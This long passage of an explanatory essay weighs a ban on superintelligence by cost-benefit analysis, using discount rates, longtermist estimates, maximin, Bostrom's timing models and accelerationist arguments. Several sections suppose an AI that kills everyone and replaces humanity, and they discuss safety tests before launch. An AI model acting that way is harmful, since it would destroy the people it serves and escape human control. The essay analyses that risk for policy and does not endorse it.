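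Official rules give priority by income, not age. HM Treasury weights money by the ratio of the national median income to the recipient's income, raised to the power of 1.3. An extra £1,000 counts as about £2,460 for a household with half the median income, and as about £410 for one with twice the median. The forgone growth from a ban would therefore count for much more if AI made poor households richer than if most of the money went to shareholders. Bostrom's argument for hurrying similarly assumes that old and poor people would receive the treatments, but his paper does not cover who would get what.

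### Risk without consent

A policy can also pass on average when most people should reject it in their own interest. In the earlier example of a population with remaining lifespans spread evenly between zero and 80 years, the break-even risk was 36% at a 3% discount rate, so building with a 30% risk passes. But everyone with more than about 38 years left, 52% of the population, would expect to lose from it. Building passes because the minority would gain more than the majority would lose.

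The winners could compensate the losers only beforehand, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also fails, because a surgeon operates on a patient who has weighed the risk and agreed to it. A company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including children and people who had explicitly refused.

Supporters of building superintelligence can reply that a ban also lacks everyone's consent. A dying woman who would take a 50% risk for a chance of recovery has not agreed to give up that chance. The reply has some force, but many people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them. Cost-benefit analysis counts an expected year of life the same whether a person loses it through being endangered or through not being rescued. An analyst can't settle this disagreement with arithmetic,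 but could report what share of people each policy would leave worse off, along with the average effect.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some critics think analysts shouldn't use probabilities here at all. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify because nothing like them has happened before. He warns that ignoring such dangers could seriously distort an analysis. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) adds that decision science has no agreed method for analyzing them.

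In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Roulette involves risk, because players know the odds. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no basis for saying how likely it is. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be talked into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. If the probability of extinction is that kind of number, the break-even table can't produce a verdict. Sunstein argues that treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help either, because that assumption is as arbitrary as any other.

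Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. Sunstein illustrates the rule with a choice devised by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B. If building superintelligence might kill everyone and a ban would only leave people as they are, the rule seems to favor the ban.

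*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation, because it would probably make people worse off. Sunstein takes more seriously a limited version that Gardiner built on the work of John Rawls. It applies when three conditions all hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the safe option, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

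Extinction clearly meets the third condition. The first is arguable, since researchers and forecasters give estimates that differ enormously. The second depends on what superintelligence would bring. If it brought only money and the curvature of utility were 2, people would lose little by banning it, but if it could end aging, most people would care a great deal about losing that chance. The maximin argument for a ban is therefore strongest where ordinary break-even analysis already supports one at fairly low risks of extinction.

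Sunstein raises three problems for the rule. Removing the worst case may impose high costs, may eliminate large benefits or "miracles", and may create new dangers whose probability is also unknown. All three apply to a ban on superintelligence. The last is the most damaging. Extinction is also the worst outcome under a ban, so comparing worst cases gives a tie. A supporter of the ban can break the tie by arguing that extinction is much more likely without it, but that argument relies on probabilities, which the rule leaves out.

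When information is missing, the 2003 Circular also suggests considering whether to defer a decision until there is more data, while counting the costs of delay. If companies are close to building superintelligence, putting off a ban means accepting the risk. A temporary ban would instead delay the decision to build it, which nobody could reverse.

### Errors to look for

The mistakes in the table below are easy to make, and several of them appear in public arguments about AI.

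| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Comparing the ban only with building at once | The appraisal has no figures for a delay, a conditional ban or safety spending |
| Treating the whole risk as the benefit of the ban | The ban has no chance of failing |
| Using different futures for harm and gains | Extinction is five years away but cures for disease never arrive, or the reverse |
| Demanding proof on one side only | The danger rests on surveys, but the gains count for nothing without clinical trials, or the reverse |
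| Counting something twice | Higher incomes appear both as growth and as a better quality of life |
| Stopping the clock too early | Deaths count in full, but years gained after the cutoff count for nothing |
| Relying on a ratio of benefits to costs | The ratio changes when an item moves from one list to the other |
| Reporting only averages | The appraisal doesn't say how results differ by age or income |

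An analyst who follows HM Treasury's instructions could appraise a ban over too short a period. The standard period for a regulation is ten years, although the Treasury lets departments agree on a longer one for policies with very long-lasting effects. At a 3% discount rate, counting only the years of life that fall within the first decade reduces the break-even risk for an immediate end to aging from 44% to 11%. The Treasury also tells analysts to ignore changes in GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the national economy. Applying that instruction to a ban on superintelligence would leave out the forgone growth.

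The earlier example shows the problem with ratios. The ban in that example avoids $51.8 trillion of harm, gives up $34.5 trillion of gains and costs $1 trillion to enforce. If the analyst counts the lost gains as a cost, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 1.5. If the analyst subtracts them from the benefits, the ratio is more than 17. The net benefit is $16.3 trillion either way.

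## What changes when future generations count

The verdicts so far are based only on what people alive today would gain or lose. Also counting future generations, as longtermists do, makes a long delay much easier to justify, but it can make a permanent ban harder to justify.

### The longtermist argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a well-known estimate of the stakes. Bostrom supposes that humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that 10 billion people could live around each of its 10¹³ stars, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. Every second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

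Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-point drop in the chance of reaching it is as bad as losing 1% of its length, or 10 million years.

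Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their main estimate is that at least 10²⁴ people are still to come, but they also test 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and that digital minds never exist.

Even the lowest figure, 10¹⁴ future lives, is enough to far outweigh the interests of people alive today. Suppose superintelligence gave all eight billion of them another 1,400 years each, or about 110 billion century-long lives in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.11 percentage points would be worth as much.

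The evidence on how much anyone can reduce the risk is much weaker. Greaves and MacAskill compare their examples with anti-malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the lowest population estimate, further asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do less good than bednets. AI safety work does far more, saving about 100 lives per $100, but only because they guess that spending $1 billion on it would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports that guess.

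Longtermists worry about more than extinction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* He also includes a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia. An analyst using the VSL must separate extinction from permanent disempowerment in the surveys of AI researchers, but one using Ord's definition would not need to.

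But the definition makes the harm harder to measure. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological successors as part of humanity's future if they matter morally as much as people do. An AI that killed everyone might then fill the galaxy with such beings. The outcome would be less bad than an empty universe if they had good lives, but could be worse if they suffered.

### Building now, waiting or never building

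Suppose superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's 2026 model with a 3% discount rate, people now alive do best if someone builds it immediately.

To count future generations, suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and that a superintelligence that went well would end those dangers and lead to a great future lasting a billion years. Waiting would then use up almost none of that future, but humanity might die out in the meantime. The best time to build is when another year of research would improve the odds of reaching that future by no more than the other dangers would reduce them. That is about 80 years from now, when the risk from superintelligence would have fallen to 9%.

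| Policy | Discounted years for the average living person | Chance of a billion-year future |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 26.0 | 80% |
| Wait 80 years, then build | 18.3 | 84% |
| Never build, and the other dangers continue | 18.2 | Almost zero |
| Never build, but people end the other dangers within 80 years | 18.2 | 92% |

For someone alive today, the 80-year wait is almost as bad as a permanent ban, because she will probably die before it ends. But a longtermist values four more percentage points far more than everything the living lose. The best wait would be about 300 years if the other dangers were a tenth as large, and over 1,400 years if there were none.

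The last two rows show what longtermists would have to establish to justify never building superintelligence. If the other dangers continue forever at 0.1% a year, humanity lasts another thousand years on average, a tiny fraction of a billion years. If people can end those dangers without superintelligence, a permanent ban gives the best chance of survival, and it is the best policy as long as the future without superintelligence would be at least 91% as good as the future with it.

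Longtermism can also be the less cautious view. Suppose the risk is 50% and no amount of research can reduce it. If superintelligence would end aging at once, a permanent ban passes a cost-benefit test on the present-people view at a 3% discount rate, because the break-even risk is 44%. But a longtermist who believes the best future without superintelligence is worth only a tenth of the best future with it should accept a risk of up to 90% rather than give it up forever. She would first want to spend a very long time making sure the risk couldn't be reduced.

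### Whether giving up superintelligence forever would be a catastrophe

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom counts anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential as an existential risk. A permanent ban on superintelligence could meet that description if people need superintelligence to settle other star systems or survive other dangers, or if the ban keeps the population small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a civilization spread across the Milky Way could contain 10³⁶ lives over its whole history, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds are possible. A ban broad enough to prevent digital minds might therefore reduce the number of future lives to a billionth of what it could have been.

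*Democratising Risk* criticizes a "techno-utopian" approach that treats failing to realize humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe and permits exceptional actions to avoid one. The criticism is persuasive where the unrealized potential is just a larger number of lives, since few people would describe a thriving galaxy with 10³⁶ lives as a catastrophe even if it could have held more. It is less persuasive if humanity would need superintelligence to survive.

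Whether a ban would be an existential catastrophe also depends on how the term is defined. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. A law that later generations can repeal leaves humanity's potential intact, so it is not an existential catastrophe by the first definition. It could be one by the second if repeal were unlikely and the future without superintelligence were much worse.

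A ban that later generations can repeal is in effect a delay of unknown length, which many longtermists would welcome. A permanent ban would require an authority that could stop every later generation from repealing it, perhaps for millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill fear that an authoritarian leader could use superintelligence to gain such lasting control. A longtermist who wants to avoid permanent mistakes therefore has reason to prefer a strong ban that later generations can still repeal.

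### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century's danger, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries in total, including this one. With a 10% risk, that is ten centuries. Removing this century's risk completely raises the chance of survival by r, so it is worth

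r × (v ÷ r) = v

which is the value of a single century. As *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains, a high risk means that the future is probably short, while a low risk leaves little to remove.

That is still a lot compared with the present-people view. If the average living person has 40 years left, removing a 10% risk of extinction gives her four more years in expectation. In Thorstad's model, removing the same risk is worth up to a century of life for everyone, or 25 times as much. Counting future generations raises the value of removing the risk, but by far less than the factors of trillions in *Astronomical Waste*.

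Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporarily high and will fall if humanity survives the next century or two. This reply supports a delay, but it is harder to use in support of a permanent ban, because something has to make the danger fall and the ban would rule out one candidate. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help countries avoid war and defend against engineered diseases. Supporters of a permanent ban who rely on a very long future need another way to make humanity safe.

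### What discounting does to distant people

Official discount rates remove most of the force of the longtermist argument. At 3%, a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of the same benefit today. At 7%, it counts for about one part in 500 trillion. At 3%, 10²⁴ people living 2,000 years from now would together count for about a fiftieth of one person alive today.

The falling British rates reduce distant benefits less than a constant 3% does. A benefit 500 years away counts for about 1 part in 5,000 on the standard schedule, and about 1 part in 40 on the schedule for health and life. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would not change his conclusion. That can be true if the rate is very low or falls towards zero, but not if it stays at 3%.

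An analyst could count future generations and still discount at 3%. A world with a constant population would then have the equivalent of 33 years ahead of it (1 ÷ 0.03), compared with 18.2 for the average living person, so the loss from extinction would less than double. But if the population stayed the same size, ending aging would add nothing to the total years lived, because people who stopped aging would be living years that someone else would otherwise have lived. No risk of extinction would then be worth taking unless superintelligence also made life better or allowed more people to live.

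The usual reasons for discounting money, such as the interest it can earn, don't apply to pain or early death. If buried nuclear waste leaks and kills a child in 2526, her death is as bad for her as it would be today. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) hold in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

One reply from defenders of discounting is that people in the distant future may never exist. This justifies giving them less weight, but only in proportion to the chance of extinction. If that chance is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, so the weight given to people living then should fall by about two-fifths, far less than a factor of a million.

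Another reply is that a government owes more to its own citizens than to strangers, just as parents owe more to their own children. This might justify giving everyone in the distant future less weight than people alive now. But a 3% discount rate also gives someone alive in 2600 a nineteenth of the weight of someone alive in 2500, and this reply can't justify that, since both are strangers to us.

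A more serious problem is that a zero rate could justify almost any sacrifice by this generation, if thousands more are still to come and all count equally. Bostrom also notes that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people. But someone worried about excessive sacrifice can directly limit how much this generation must give up, without holding that a death matters less because it comes later.

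Mogensen takes roughly that route in *Staking Our Future*. He rejects the principle that people must do whatever has the best results when the stakes are high enough. A dying man could agree that an 80-year wait would be best for the future as a whole and still deny that he has a duty to give up his chance of a cure.

### What democracies would accept

Shulman and Thornley share many longtermist concerns but don't want governments to act on the argument from future lives. They object that it demands too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, then almost any sacrifice by people today is justified for a tiny reduction in that risk. A government that believed this might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all,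 and voters would remove it from office.

They propose that longtermists should push for governments to do whatever passes a cost-benefit test, and claim that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as spending more for the sake of future generations. First, the best measures for protecting future generations, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new diseases, also save lives soon, so they already pass the test. Second, further spending achieves less and less, partly because measures overlap. In their example, engineered diseases pose a 1% existential risk. Safer laboratories or a monitoring network alone would halve that risk, but both together would remove only three-quarters of it.

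Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, do little for people alive today. To justify funding them, Shulman and Thornley would add altruistic willingness to pay to the analysis, meaning what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. The US Justice Department did this when it assessed rules on wheelchair access and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each to protect the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it.

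That amount could grow if people thought more about the future. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

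One objection to the proposal is that it works less well outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and a much lower official value for preventing a death, so the $400 billion package would fail a British test by a wide margin. Another is that, even in the United States, a package that passes as a whole may contain parts that fail, and a careful analyst would drop them. Both problems widen the gap between what cost-benefit analysis would fund and what longtermists want.

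Critics also doubt that longtermism requires ruining the present for the sake of the future. People can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. Ord himself suggests a long-term target of only about 1% of world output for protecting humanity. Politicians can also lead public opinion instead of following it, as some did in ending slavery. These are fair points, but officials can use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much to pay for a given cut in risk, which they can't do from a limit on sacrifice alone.

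### Applying the compromise to a ban

The claim that a cost-benefit policy captures most of the available safety is plausible for spending, because present and future people want the same vaccines and research, but they prefer different launch dates for superintelligence. The next table assumes that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The results for present people are Bostrom's at a 3% discount rate, and the other results still assume a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

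| Risk today | Best for people now alive | Best if future generations count | Share of the possible cut in risk that the first policy achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build at once, at a 5% risk | Wait 16 years, until the risk is 0.9% | None |
| 20% | Wait 2.6 years, until the risk is 15% | Wait 29 years, until the risk is 0.9% | 25% |
| 50% | Wait 11.3 years, until the risk is 15% | Wait 38 years, until the risk is 0.9% | 71% |

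The policy that is best for living people achieves most of the possible cut in risk only in the last row, and even there it leaves a 15% chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to the timing of superintelligence. Their reasons for it don't apply, since waiting isn't another safety program with diminishing returns, and its main drawback is that people would miss out on longer lives and higher incomes.

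The objection about smaller countries matters less for a ban than for spending. A smaller country has fewer lives to lose but also fewer to lengthen, so its break-even risk is about the same as a larger country's.

Altruistic willingness to pay would do little to close the gap. In the example where superintelligence ends aging at once, one percentage point of risk shortens the average person's life by about a third of a discounted year, worth roughly $200,000 at HHS's value. To lower the break-even risk by one point, each American would have to be willing to pay about $11,000 a year for life. At $5 a year, it would fall by less than a thousandth of a point. People might pay far more to prevent extinction than to build refuges, but only the closest cases would change unless they cared about future generations almost as much as about their own survival.

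Economists often hesitate to count altruism because people who care about others also care about the costs those others bear. Shulman and Thornley correctly reply that future generations won't have to pay for refuges built today. A permanent ban, however, would burden future generations by depriving them of whatever superintelligence could have given them. An analyst who counts what citizens would pay to make sure that future people exist should also count what they would pay to give those people better lives. The survey also supports this, since respondents cared most about extinction when they imagined a much better future, and superintelligence might be needed to achieve that future.

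Voters might nevertheless accept a ban more readily than its cost-benefit result suggests, because it needs no large tax increase and nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt superintelligence would have cured. Keeping the ban in place would be harder than passing it. If safety research succeeded, each new generation of sick and elderly voters would have a stronger reason to demand repeal, and most longtermists would eventually agree with them.

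## The accelerationists' claims put into the same accounts

Accelerationists want AI to develop faster, or at least want governments not to slow it down. Many say that delay kills people. Safety agencies routinely put a monetary value on preventing deaths, so an analyst can test this claim by the same rules as the case for a ban.

### What accelerationists say is at stake

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His examples, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reprints, were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

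Those examples are a weak argument against banning superintelligence. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly 2% of all deaths, but a narrowly written ban would leave self-driving cars legal. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. The first question was fair in 2023, but the Sanders-Casar bill is worded so broadly that it could now cover a general AI research assistant.

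The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, argues from physics instead. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by one of its founders, who writes under the pseudonym Beff, describes life, intelligence and markets as products of matter's tendency to capture more and more energy. Beff wants people to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations, and says the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. Beff could count it as progress if AI replaced humanity and spread across the galaxy, an outcome that a government appraisal would count as the death of every citizen.

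Even if physics favors such a future, it doesn't follow that people should help bring it about. A reader made this point under the notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

Beff also argues, more practically, that societies are too complex for governments to predict or control, so regulation mostly suppresses the experiments that help people adapt. This is a reason to expect a ban to have unforeseen costs. But if nobody can predict the effects of a regulation, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the effects of superintelligence. Adapting through experiments also depends on people surviving the ones that fail.

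Other opponents of a ban appeal to national power. According to Cappelletti, President Trump talks about winning the race to superintelligence and has resisted calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An appraisal has no entry for being ahead of China, so an analyst would have to identify what Americans would gain from the lead, such as higher profits or a lower risk of war, and value those gains.

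Some opponents in the press make more modest claims. The Daily News' *Don't slow down AI innovation* (2026) suggests that AI may enrich life even more than cell phones and the internet did, and reports that extinction is possible but "not likely". But a 10% risk is also unlikely, and under some of the earlier assumptions it is enough for a ban to pass a cost-benefit test. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommends regulation and security instead of a ban, and an analyst could appraise that approach as one of the alternatives.

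Among accelerationists, Matthew Barnett (2026) comes closest to the language of policy appraisal, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He argues from the interests of the billions of people alive today, who could get better medicine, higher incomes and a wider choice of products. He gives little weight to effects over billions of years because nobody can predict them. He points out that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years.

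Barnett also thinks the argument from astronomical numbers of future lives applies better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nothing behind, but an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilization. He concludes that the loss to weigh is eight billion lives, which is terrible but not astronomical. This persuades only people who think the AI civilization would be worth about as much as a human one. It makes no difference on the present-people view, which already excludes future lives.

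His best argument is that most stories about AI killing everyone assume it would be extraordinarily capable, and such an AI could also cure aging. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be able to provide only small benefits. But it doesn't establish how likely the AI is to use its abilities for people rather than against them.

### What a year's delay costs

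About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At DOT's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, preventing a year's deaths would be worth $881 trillion, about seven times the world economy's annual output. A US cost-benefit analysis would mainly count the roughly 3.1 million deaths in the United States, which would be worth $44 trillion to prevent.

To treat either figure as the cost of a year's delay, an analyst would have to assume that superintelligence prevents every death from the day it arrives. A delay of one year actually moves each future cure back by a year, so people lose one year's worth of prevented deaths, at whatever date the cures would have started to work:

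cost of one year's delay = D × s × V ÷ (1 + r)ᴸ

D is the number of deaths a year, and s is the share of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent but ordinary medicine and narrower AI would not. V is the value of preventing one death, r is the discount rate, and L is the number of years between launch and the cures. The inputs below are invented, except for the official values per death and per life-year.

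| | Generous answer | Cautious answer | How much the gap matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American deaths a year | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | No difference |
| Share prevented | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| Wait for the cures | None | 20 years, discounted at 7% | 3.9 times |
| Value of preventing one death | $14.2 million | $4.3 million | 3.3 times |
| Cost of one year's delay | $40 trillion | $340 billion | About 115 times |

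The generous answer is roughly that superintelligence ends aging, as in Bostrom's model. In the cautious answer, superintelligence cures some diseases of old age, and each person it saves lives five more years before dying of something else. The $4.3 million is the value of those five years at HHS's rate of $1,030,000 per life-year.

The gap depends most on the share of deaths prevented. The choice of official discount rate matters little. At 3%, the cautious figure rises only to about $490 billion, because HHS uses a lower value for a life-year at that rate.

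Claims about the medical benefits of general-purpose AI affect both the share of cures a ban would give up and the wait for them. In the discussion of his post, Barnett doubted that narrow medical AI could cure cancer or reverse aging, since medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. He argued that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because nobody had built the industry that supplies their liquid helium. If he is right, a narrow ban gives up more cures than its supporters may think. But the same example suggests that even a superintelligence would have to wait for factories and supply chains, which makes each year's delay less costly at official discount rates.

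Both totals leave out higher incomes and apply only if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone. If the risk of extinction is 10%, an analyst should reduce them by a tenth. The break-even risks in the earlier sections already include deaths that superintelligence might prevent, so adding the daily toll would count those deaths twice.

### How much safety a delay has to buy

Any safety gained from the delay counts as a benefit. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $48 trillion to 340 million Americans. Leaving aside the benefit of postponing the danger itself, a year's delay is worthwhile on the generous answer if it cuts the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. On the cautious answer, a cut of 0.007 points, or about 1 in 14,000, is enough.

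The 0.8-point figure doesn't depend on the VSL, because it is the share of Americans who would die during the year for lack of superintelligence. A 0.8-point risk of extinction would kill the same share in expectation.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The one-year delay passes easily on either answer. The ten-year delay passes on the cautious answer but fails on the generous one, which requires a ten-year delay to cut the risk by about eight points. If superintelligence brought its cures at once and prevented about 11% of deaths, the ten-year delay would break even. Barnett says nearly a billion people would die during those ten years. At current and projected death rates, the number is closer to 700 million, and some of them would die even with superintelligence.

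He also believes the risk is very low and waiting would barely reduce it, because planes, cars and anesthesia became safer through real-world use rather than pauses. That is a fair description of those technologies, and it may hold for the ordinary faults of AI. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because nearly everyone was still alive afterward, and no one could learn from an AI failure that killed everyone.

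One objection to this kind of exchange rate is that applying it repeatedly would be disastrous. Someone who accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year to avoid a year's delay would have a 63% chance of ending humanity within a century. The objection would be decisive if the choice came up every year. It is weaker if launching superintelligence is a single gamble, as it is in most models, but not if every new generation of AI brings a new danger.

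Using the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day also weakens the case for launching superintelligence soon in Bostrom's timing model. The model's death rate is about three times the real one, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the discount rate is 3%, the actual toll means the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 5%, rather than 15%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is more than ten years instead of 2.6.

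### The comparison with risky surgery

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

His preferred comparison is heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill her at once or give her many more years. Whether she should have it depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she discounts later years, how much better her life would be afterward and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available.

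Surgery is a better comparison than roulette, but Bostrom's patient expects to live only several more months. If she has six months left and the surgery would give her 40 years, it raises her life expectancy at any risk of death below about 99%. The average living person already has 40 years left. If surgery would add 20 years to that, it raises life expectancy only if the risk of death is below 33%. Humanity resembles the dying patient only if superintelligence would bring centuries of life, and if those centuries count for nearly as much as the next few decades.

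One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous a finished system is, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to delay if it keeps failing. The tests usually identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

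Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation, mainly because nobody really controls the launch date and a clumsy attempt to change it could make things worse. An accelerationist who cites the paper as proof that governments should hurry therefore claims more than Bostrom does.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper, and his replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds that denial inadequate. He calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

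Haggstrom's strongest objection is that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. When a forum commenter raised a similar objection to the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision and that others can analyze her options to help her choose. This reply defends doing the analysis but does not explain how eight billion people would make the decision.

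Haggstrom also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He expects that few ordinary people would say they would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but it matters a great deal because an official appraisal is supposed to rest on people's own willingness to pay. If most people would refuse a 1% risk, the break-even risk for longer life alone would be below 1%, and a ban would look much better than in any of the earlier tables. Researchers could ask this in a survey, as they do for smaller risks, although the answers would be hard to trust.

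In a web forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to the 97% figure from Bostrom's simplest model. The commenter described a treatment that gives 3% of people another 1,400 years but certainly kills the other 97%. Under the model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet nearly everybody would find it monstrous. Extinction seems even worse, since nobody would be left to carry on.

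Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure only marks the risk below which life expectancy rises, and the simple model ignores who gains and who loses. That is true, but launching at high risks can also be optimal in his more elaborate models. The commenter calculated that if the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch in the model without discounting is when the risk has fallen to 32%.

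Bostrom added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people would agree, but anyone who relies on that difference can't also agree with Andreessen that delaying a cure is a form of murder, because failing to provide a cure is no more like killing by lottery than launching a dangerous AI is.

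Other commenters complained that the paper ignores people's wish for their children and the world to continue. One suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though nothing is lost if only the well-being of living people counts. The same commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out.

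Bostrom answered that he regards the present-people view as only one part of a more plausible mixture. He repeated that people's concern for their aging parents counts against the argument about children. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He also pointed out that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might live over future eons.

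That last reply reasonably defends the present-people view as an approximation for most policies. But the infertility example suggests that the approximation is worst for extinction, and appraising superintelligence requires putting a value on extinction. Adding altruistic willingness to pay could correct for this, but only if the amounts were very large.

Critics also said that the assumptions guaranteed the conclusion, since if only superintelligence could make people nearly immortal, people who care only about their own lifespans should gamble on it. Bostrom shows that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but one reader noted that he never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom responded with a few remarks and no numbers. The omission is serious because a good chance of ending aging by other means would greatly lower the break-even risk.

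### Which claims survive

Accelerationists are right that standard rules count forgone cures as a cost. A drug regulator that requires a two-year trial lets some patients die who would have lived with earlier treatment. An honest appraisal counts those patients as well as the people the trial saves from a harmful drug. Supporters of a ban who ignore deaths that the forgone cures would have prevented make the same kind of mistake as accelerationists who ignore deaths that a ban could prevent.

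Cost-benefit analysis does not support the claim that any slowing is unjustifiable. That claim requires a low risk of extinction, very large and early benefits, or a delay that adds almost no safety. On the generous answer and at a 3% discount rate, a year's delay fails the cost-benefit test if the risk of extinction is 0.38%. It narrowly fails at 5%, even if research removes a tenth of the risk that year. At 10%, it passes if research removes a tenth of the risk but fails if research removes only a hundredth. On the cautious answer, a year's delay passes even if the risk is 0.38% and research achieves nothing, because postponing the danger by a year is worth more than the cures.

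Some people building AI also reject the claim. Haggstrom had worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to build AI at full speed. By December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, and safety experts were objecting that his plan would still allow dangerous progress.

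Accelerationists have a stronger case against a permanent ban than against a delay, because a ban gives up cures every year, not just for the length of the delay.
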